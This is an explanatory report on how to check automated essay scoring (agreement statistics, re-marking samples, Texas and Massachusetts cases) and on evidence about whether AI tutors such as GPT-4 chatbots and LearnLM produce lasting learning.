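Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, a gap of four marks counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

The κ for a whole test can be high even if the software fails completely on one question. Suppose a test has ten essay questions, with the same number of essays for each. Humans and software both mark the essays from 0 to 4 and use all five marks equally often. If their marks were paired at random, the average squared difference would be 4. On nine questions, the two marks differ by one point for 40% of essays and match for the rest. On the tenth, a fault makes the software's marks unrelated to the humans'.

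| | Average squared difference | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine sound questions | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| The failing question | 4.0 | 0 |
| All ten together | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The combined figure is well above Texas's minimum of 0.7, even though the marks on one question are worthless. Texas would catch this fault because it calculates κ separately for each question.

Even separate figures might not reveal a fault like the one in Massachusetts, which affected about 1 essay in 540. If those essays were spread evenly over the questions and each had lost six marks, the average squared difference would rise by only 0.07 and, with the same chance figure of 4, κ would fall by less than 0.02. Kappa measures the software's general quality well, but rare, large errors need a different rule, such as having an expert read every essay on which human and software differ by three marks or more.

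### What a 10% sample can find

Suppose the software gives wrong marks to 20 essays on one question, and humans re-mark a random 10% of essays. On average they will re-mark two of the 20. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that they re-mark none, and a 39% chance of at most one. If 5,000 pupils answered the question, humans will re-mark about 500 essays, and two wrong marks among them are easy to mistake for ordinary disagreement.

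Looking at the results by school would help if the errors are concentrated in one school. If all 20 come from a school with 60 essays, a 10% sample would include about six of that school's essays, two of them scored wrongly. Two errors in six essays are much easier to notice than two in 500. The state could also re-mark 20 essays from every school, which would find about seven of the errors at this one.

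A quota for each question does the same for questions that few pupils answer. If only 200 pupils take a make-up version of the test, a 10% sample contains 20 of their essays, which is too few to judge the software on that version. A minimum of 100 essays would include about half of any errors. Quotas require more marking, so a state might reserve them for new questions and small groups. As with the random re-reading of X-rays, the markers should not see the software's score, and Texas hides it from them.

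A random 10% sample of the 1,400 essays would include about 140, or more if some came from grade 10, so chance doesn't explain why the re-marking didn't reveal the fault in Massachusetts. The sample may have contained large disagreements that nobody examined individually among some 75,000 re-marked essays. The fault could also have occurred after the re-marking, for example when a computer copied the marks into pupils' records, or affected only essays outside the sample.

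Crocker-Roberge told Boston.com that re-marking 10% of essays may not be enough for high-stakes results. A 20% sample would have included about 280 of the affected essays instead of about 140, but the larger sample might have made no difference if nobody followed up on the 140. If the fault came after the re-marking, the state would need to check the final marks instead.

### Zeros in Texas

Texas began automated scoring of written answers on its STAAR tests in December 2023. The decision surprised some educators, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers*. In the first round, the number of pupils who got zero for their writing rose sharply, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), and critics blamed the software. State officials pointed to other causes, including the large number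 of pupils retaking the test.

That explanation is plausible, since pupils who retake a test have often failed it before. The marking scheme also makes it easy to score zero. An essay with a controlling idea can still get 0 for ideas if it has little organisation or development, and it then automatically gets 0 for spelling and grammar. The clearest check would be for humans to re-mark a random sample of the zeros without knowing the software's marks.

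According to the technical report for spring 2024, humans gave the final mark to about 28% of 9.7 million answers. These included a random sample, answers with unusual features, and answers the software marked with low confidence. Every question met the state's limits. But the report can't settle the issue, because it covers a later round of tests and its agreement statistics leave out the essays to which the software gave zero by rule.

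The software gave an automatic zero to essays of eight words or fewer, and to those in which at least 80% of the text matched the passage, question or instructions. Including blank answers and a few smaller categories, about 16% of third-graders' essays, or some 56,000, got automatic zeros. No human marker read them, because the random sample for human marking came only from the remaining essays.

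Most of these zeros were probably right, since eight words are too few for an essay. But if the copying rule wrongly gave a zero to a child who had quoted heavily, none of the routine checks would find the mistake. A similar rule could explain why an essay worth 6 got 0 in Lowell, though nobody has confirmed that one was involved. Re-marking a random 1% of the automatic zeros would give markers only about 560 more third-grade essays.

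Texas has a sensible defence against drift. Its scoring software is not generative AI and doesn't learn from one answer to the next. However, its maker, Cambium Assessment, retrains it once during the testing period on human marks from the random sample of that spring's answers, then runs the new version on every answer. The final marks therefore reflect how pupils wrote that year as well as how earlier pupils wrote when the state tried out the questions.

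The state has a strong financial reason to keep the software. A spokesman for the Texas Education Agency said that marking every essay by hand would take four to five times as many markers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Other states rely on such software even more. GovTech reports that an automated system alone scored about 90% of the essays on two sets of New Jersey state tests in the year before the state introduced its new tests.

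### Appeals by teachers and families

Texas districts can ask a human to re-mark a test. They made 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 the next year and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

These figures don't measure how often the software is wrong. Districts appeal tests on which a higher mark would be useful, and two careful markers often differ by a point, so some of the increases reflect ordinary disagreement rather than mistakes. Humans had given the original marks in 42% of the tests that went up, so the appeals correct human marking as well. Humans mark only about a quarter of the answers, but they get the hardest essays, so the 42% doesn't show that they mark worse than the software. Fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests had their marks changed, but most answers were never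 read a second time, so this figure doesn't measure the error rate either.

The success rate of rescoring requests also varies with which tests districts submit. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) gives results from several districts near San Antonio. In Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, scores changed on 133 of 452 tests in grades 3 to 8 (29%), but on only 11 of 145 high-school English tests (8%). Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests, and 34% received a higher score. The Dallas district estimates that these requests and the state's automatic reviews together raised five schools' official ratings.

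A district that appeals pays $50 for each test whose score doesn't change. If the rest of Dallas's scores stayed the same, its appeals cost about $168,000, which a small or poor district may not risk. Texas now re-marks essays automatically, at no charge, when a pupil is one point short of the next performance level. This helps with small errors near a boundary, but a pupil who wrongly loses six points will often be too far below the next level to qualify. A better trigger for catching large errors would be a zero on the essay from a pupil who did well on the rest of the test.

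Teachers can spot that kind of mismatch because they know their pupils' work. In Mississippi, a contractor wrongly scored thousands of state tests. Officials noticed a dip in the results but couldn't confirm an error. Many districts realised something was wrong as soon as they saw individual pupils' scores, according to Our Tupelo's *Vendor scored thousands of state tests incorrectly, MDE finds*.

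Massachusetts gives teachers little time to report what they notice. The department's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) set a reporting window of 6 to 11 August, four working days in the summer holidays, and ruled out later reports. The Lowell teacher had raised the problem weeks earlier, possibly because schools get some results in early-release files, which Kelley (2025) covers in training slides for schools. In 2026, according to the department's *Student Assessment Updates*, schools had access to a second version of the English results by 18 June, but the reporting window did not open until August.

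Families have even less chance to report errors in time. Boston 25 News' *New MCAS results show gains in math, declines in English and science* (2026) reports that in 2026 they could see preliminary results online for the first time. But according to the department's *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026), the website opened to them on 14 August, four days after the window for reporting errors had closed, and errors reported after the window closed would not be corrected in the child's report or the official results. Opening the website nine days earlier would have let parents use the same window as schools.

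## AI tutors in classrooms: practice scores and lasting learning

An AI tutor helps pupils while they work, so it can raise their practice scores even if they learn nothing. In an experiment at a Turkish high school, pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems than their classmates but did worse on a later exam taken without it. Schools often judge AI tools by logins and hours saved, which don't measure learning. A short test without the tool can detect this problem. There is little evidence on whether pupils keep what they learn from AI tutors for a whole school year.

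### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 pupils in autumn 2023. Their working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute maths sessions for about 50 classes, covering roughly 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised on a set of problems, then sat a closed-book exam without computers. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

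The classes differed only in how pupils practised. Some had just their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, whose instructions contained the problem and told it to act as a tutor. The rest used GPT Tutor, whose instructions also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The school had placed pupils in these classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

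| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. A rough 95% confidence interval for the exam loss is 1 to 10 points, so the harm is statistically significant but its size is uncertain. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how much they remembered months later.

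Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse on the exam mainly because they relied on the chatbot, since a pupil who asks for the solution skips the work of finding it. The chatbot's mistakes could also have misled pupils. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent most often, it was right only 51% of the time, and most of its errors were in the reasoning. On problems where such errors were common, pupils' practice scores fell sharply, but there was no clear additional loss on the matching exam problems. The researchers did not test the effect of reliance directly, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having correct solutions and in withholding them.

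#### What a dashboard would have shown

On a dashboard of practice scores, students using GPT Tutor would have ranked first, those using GPT Base second and those without AI last. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored lowest, and the other two groups scored nearly the same.

A practice score combines what the pupil can do with what the tool contributes. Suppose a boy can solve 3 problems out of 10, and the chatbot gives him correct answers to 2 more. The dashboard shows a score of 5, even if the chatbot's help kept him from learning to solve one of those 2 by struggling with it.

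During practice, both tools also narrowed the gap between weak and strong pupils. A school might have reported this as progress on equality, but the gap did not narrow significantly on the exam. Surveying pupils would not have revealed the problem either. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it.

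#### When ordinary chatbots help

An unrestricted chatbot can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and provided ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead.

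Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9% mainly had it do the work, and they submitted better essays than students without AI but lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. This group probably had fewer than ten people, and they chose how to use the tool, so the comparison is weak evidence, though it fits the Turkish result. Pupils can copy the answer to a maths problem, while undergraduates facing a test on gene editing have more reason to ask for an explanation.

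Withholding answers isn't reliably better either. In their November 2026 update of Stanford University's evidence review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial with 199 US college students. Those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation later scored higher than those who first received encouragement and hints. Teachers' knowledge of their own course may matter more than whether the tutor withholds answers. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from tools that instructors designed, and GPT Tutor also depended on teachers' solutions and notes. A school can't tell from a product's description which of these results it will get.

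### LearnLM on the Eedi platform

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of LearnLM, a Google language model trained for teaching, on the online maths platform Eedi. The trial included 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools, and human tutors checked every message the AI wrote.

When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 pupils, this was a pre-written hint about their mistake. The other 74 chatted with a human tutor, and for each session the platform randomly chose whether the tutor would work alone or supervise LearnLM. The model received the question, the wrong answer, the misconception behind it, and instructions to ask guiding questions without giving away the answer. The tutor then approved, edited or replaced the model's draft. The pupil's screen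 looked the same in both kinds of session.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. About 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. Another 20% changed the tone.

The tutors found no harmful messages and five factual errors, which the researchers report as 0.1% of all drafts. The true error rate could be higher, because the later review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced and would have missed any error that a tutor had approved by mistake. Finding no harmful messages among 3,617 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,200. At that rate, 10,000 pupils who each received 100 messages would get more than 800 harmful ones in total.

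| Pupils who | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected their mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Only the last row measures whether pupils could solve a new problem without help. The paper's summary presents LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors as a finding, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. There is much stronger evidence that either kind of tutoring helps pupils correct a mistake more than a hint does.

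#### What randomising each session can't show

A pupil in the tutoring group might have LearnLM one week and a human tutor the next. This makes the comparison fair even with few pupils, because strong and weak pupils appear on both sides. But the design can't measure effects that build up over time. A pupil's mark in a July exam would reflect both kinds of session, with no way to separate their effects. If a term of chatting with LearnLM made pupils give up sooner when working alone, the trial would not have shown it.

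The comparison can also miss real benefits. Suppose LearnLM teaches a student to check her working, which raises her chance of success on every later topic from 60% to 66%. She then does equally well after sessions with a human, so the two kinds of session look the same. Tutors can also spread the benefit to sessions without LearnLM. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from supervising LearnLM, and they may have used its style of questioning when they worked alone.

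The LearnLM Team recommends that future trials give each pupil one kind of support throughout, follow them for several months and use outside exams.

#### Removing the human checker

The trial compared a qualified teacher using AI with a qualified teacher working alone. It therefore provides little evidence of how LearnLM would perform without a teacher, which is the use that would save the most money.

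In a conversation with ten AI messages, the chance that a tutor would leave all ten unchanged is 0.744¹⁰, or about 5%, if edits fall at random. Edits probably cluster in difficult conversations, so more than 5% of conversations this long would need no changes, but without a tutor's edits, a pupil in a difficult one would receive several messages that a tutor thought unsuitable. One tutor said that pupils often "just got frustrated, and then they lost complete interest in the question". The trial can't show how many would have given up if nobody had stepped in.

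Removing the human tutors also removes their approval data. A falling approval rate on one topic would alert Eedi to a problem there within days. A rising rate is harder to interpret because tutors, like the clinicians at Stanford Health Care, may have stopped checking carefully. A school that uses an unsupervised AI tutor could have a teacher read a random sample of conversations instead.

*StudentBench* (2026) offers some evidence on AI tutors that work with less supervision. The tutors decided what to teach, planned the lessons, tutored students and wrote the practice problems and answer keys. Their students were preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and made gains equivalent to those of students with human tutors, where "equivalent" means within 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is larger than the harm from GPT Base, about 0.2 standard deviations of exam scores,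 although the two studies used different scales.

A trial in Sierra Leone comes closer to ordinary schooling. Walker and colleagues report on 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8, in a trial where teachers used Google's Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with standard teaching, and pupils who were already strong gained more. Teachers set the objectives and led class discussions, so the result may not apply to a pupil alone with a chatbot.

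### Good feedback and feedback that students use

A school can read a sample of conversations to check whether the tutor's advice is sound, but this won't show what pupils do with the advice. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) looked at both in 10,235 code submissions to an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. When a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor commented on it, and the student could try again as often as they liked.

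The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the newer one first looked for likely misconceptions on a list that instructors had written. Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated each comment on eight qualities. It also compared the student's code before and after the comment and judged, sentence by sentence, whether the student had used the advice. The researchers calculated two scores:

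use = sentences the student acted on / all sentences in the comment

success = sentences applied correctly / sentences the student acted on

If a comment has five sentences and the student acts on four of them, three correctly, use is 80% and success is 75%.

| | 2024 tutor | 2025 tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that identified the mistake | 94% | 98% |
| Comments with correct, relevant guidance | 89% | 90% |
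| Comments that made the next step clear | 89% | 88% |
| Use, range over five assignments | 64–74% | 81–86% |
| Success, assignment 1 | 26% | 56% |
| Success, assignment 4 | 60% | 56% |

The tutors' comments were nearly equal in quality, but students used more of the newer tutor's advice, by 9 to 21 percentage points on each assignment. They also applied its advice correctly more often in the first two assignments, but not in the later ones.

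The new tutor may not be the only cause of the improvement. Different students took the course each year, and those in 2025 had better chatbots available outside the course. If a student copied a fix from one of those chatbots, GPT-4.1 might have counted the change as a response to the tutor's comment. Niousha and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's judgements against human ones on only 20 interactions for each kind of rating.

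Students can also use feedback without learning from it. A tutor that dictated the corrected program line by line could score 100% on both use and success, and GPT Base might have scored well for the same reason. Cleared alerts at Penda in Nairobi were similarly hard to interpret, because clinicians may have improved their care or only their notes. Low use is still worth tracking, because students can't learn from advice they ignore. When use is high, evaluators need to test students without the tutor before calling it a success.

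### When usage logs can support a claim

Schools and vendors have logs of every session, and it is tempting to use them to decide which product works best. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that records kept for monitoring often can't support such comparisons. Their case study is self-driving cars, whose makers must report certain crashes. The four problems they describe have close parallels in schools:

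- The record may measure something other than the claim. A log of completed lessons doesn't measure what pupils can do alone.
- Use may differ. If pupils at one school report 30 wrong answers and pupils at another report 10, the first school's tutor looks worse. If the first school's pupils sent 60,000 messages and the second's sent 10,000, its error rate is half as high.
- Conditions may differ. A good record in algebra doesn't show that a tutor can teach history.
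- Recording may differ. A product with a prominent button for reporting mistakes will collect more complaints than one that hides it.

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who compares systems using such data should first state what ability they mean to judge, how they measure it, how much and where each system was used, how the data were produced and what the comparison is. They don't test whether this leads to better decisions. Their proposal does help explain why nobody could have detected the harm from GPT Base logs, which included neither results without the tool nor a group that had never used it.

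Logs can support stronger claims if they cover both unsupervised work and supervised tests. Walker and colleagues describe a study of 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a maths platform used from grade 5 to college. The study compares written problems with graphs, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on written problems than on graphs when unsupervised. In supervised tests, their odds of answering written problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to graphs. The comparison accounts for anything that made students worse at maths in general, but another change could have affected written problems at the same time.

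### What schools measure

In a 2025 survey cited by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, more than half of US middle- and high-school pupils reported using AI for school. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), a report from the US education non-profit Bellwether, says that most tools are judged by what is easiest to count, such as logins, hours saved and features used.

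Bellwether calls these "outputs" and contrasts them with outcomes, such as better mathematics or teachers who stay in the job. It recommends that, before buying a tool, a school write down the steps it expects to lead to the outcome it wants. For an AI maths tutor, the steps might be the licence and staff training, two sessions a week, 40 minutes of use per pupil, and finally higher marks on a test taken without the tutor. If use is high but marks don't rise, the school knows that the last step failed, whereas a school that counted only minutes would report a success.

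It is uncertain how much time AI saves teachers. Bellwether cites a survey in which teachers who used AI at least monthly estimated that it saved them 2.9 hours a week. In a randomised trial with 259 science teachers in England, those with ChatGPT saved about 25 minutes a week on lesson preparation, with no detected loss of quality. The survey covered more kinds of work, which explains some of the sevenfold gap, but teachers may also overestimate the time they save.

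AI tools that save teachers time can harm pupils. Walker and colleagues describe a term-long trial in Türkiye that gave secondary teachers a chatbot. The teachers used it mostly to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Average exam scores did not change, but pupils became less motivated and less confident, and scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been performing below the median. A district that measured only the hours teachers saved would not have detected these effects.

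Completion rates can mislead in either direction. In a US trial, more pupils started and finished their assignments when teachers received AI summaries, but their results did not improve significantly. In another, with 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8, an AI tutor slowed practice down, so pupils completed fewer questions. On a dashboard, this would have looked like a failure, though working slowly might have helped them learn. Scores on a delayed test showed no statistically significant overall benefit or harm.

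In its product safety standards for generative AI in schools, England's Department for Education asks suppliers to record pupils' prompts and the software's responses, to alert a supervisor when a pupil seeks harmful content or appears to disclose a safeguarding problem, and to give schools reports that non-specialists can understand. The alerts can protect a pupil the same day. A school might also use the logs to see which pupils keep asking for complete answers, but it would still have to test those pupils without the tool to find out what they had learned.

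### Short experiments and long trials

Like hospital software, an AI tutor can change before researchers finish evaluating it. By the time the LearnLM trial was published, Google had built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models, and the paper recommended that anyone repeating the study use a newer model. This pace of change is the main argument for short experiments, which compare two versions of a tool and measure the result within days.

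Eedi, for example, could test whether LearnLM should stop asking questions once a pupil has explained the answer. Suppose 60% of pupils now succeed on the next topic and the change would raise this to 65%. The number of sessions needed for each version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

If the platform ran 500 sessions a day, it would have enough sessions in about six days and could test another change the following week. A year-long trial could compare only a few versions, and some would be obsolete by the end.

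A short experiment is useful only if its quick measure predicts lasting learning, and it may not. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports results for Tutor CoPilot, which suggests responses to human tutors during live maths sessions. When tutors had the tool, 66% of pupils passed the test at the end of a lesson, compared with 62% when tutors did not, but end-of-year exam results did not improve significantly. The gain may have faded, or it may have lasted but been too small to detect in an exam that covers much more than the tutored lessons.

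Long trials can test for effects that a short experiment misses, such as growing reliance on the tool or a drop in pupils' interest as the novelty wears off. They need many pupils because the effects on a broad exam are likely to be small. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial needs about 1,570 pupils in each group if it randomises individuals, and considerably more if it randomises whole classes.

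A long trial is less likely to become obsolete if it tests a teaching method that can outlast any one model. In a five-month Python course in Taiwan, 770 high-school students had the same AI tutor. For some, the software chose the next practice problem based on how they were working, while the others followed a fixed order from easy to hard. Walker and colleagues report that students with the adapted order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification test taken without AI. A school could apply that finding to next year's model, then run a short experiment to check that the new model hadn't made things worse.

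### Results over a full school year

Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in March 2026, found only 20 studies that could show cause and effect among more than 800 papers. The November update raised the total to 52. Most of the added studies took place in colleges and universities. Walker and colleagues conclude that the evidence still doesn't show whether AI tools produce long-term learning gains.

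The only study they describe as lasting an academic year dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. It involved about 19,000 pupils at 178 schools in Brazil and tested software that gave feedback on practice essays. Pupils with the software wrote better essays than those without it, and adding human graders did not improve the essays further. This is good evidence that automated feedback can help for a whole year, but unlike a chatbot, the software could not write pupils' essays for them.

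Studies that lasted a term or followed students for several weeks are less encouraging. In a US university mathematics course, students with an AI tutor did better on homework but not on exams taken without it. Among 28,833 students in an online economics course in Türkiye, personalised AI messages slightly raised midterm marks but had no significant effect on final exam scores. Brazilian undergraduates who had prepared a presentation with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had prepared without it.

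Some results from US state exams are more favourable. Sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, a reading and writing tool that asks questions and gives feedback, scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's English test than comparable pupils without it, and 10.5 points higher on the Texas test in a separate study. Neither study assigned pupils at random, so the schools that adopted the tool may have differed in other ways. In the Texas study, a different reading test showed no significant benefit.

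A group of schools could measure an AI tutor's effect over a year without keeping it from anyone. Half of the classes, chosen at random, would use the tutor for fractions but not for geometry, and the other half would do the reverse. At the end of the year, everyone would sit the same exam without AI. Suppose the classes that used the tutor for fractions are 4 points ahead in fractions and 2 points ahead in geometry. They are ahead in both topics because they are about 3 points stronger overall, and the tutor adds about 1 point in the topic it covers.

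The design shares a weakness with the Eedi trial. If a year with the tutor made pupils less willing to work through hard problems alone, their marks would be lower in both topics, and comparing the topics would not reveal the effect. Measuring it would require some classes to go the whole year without the tutor, which is easier to arrange before every school has bought one.
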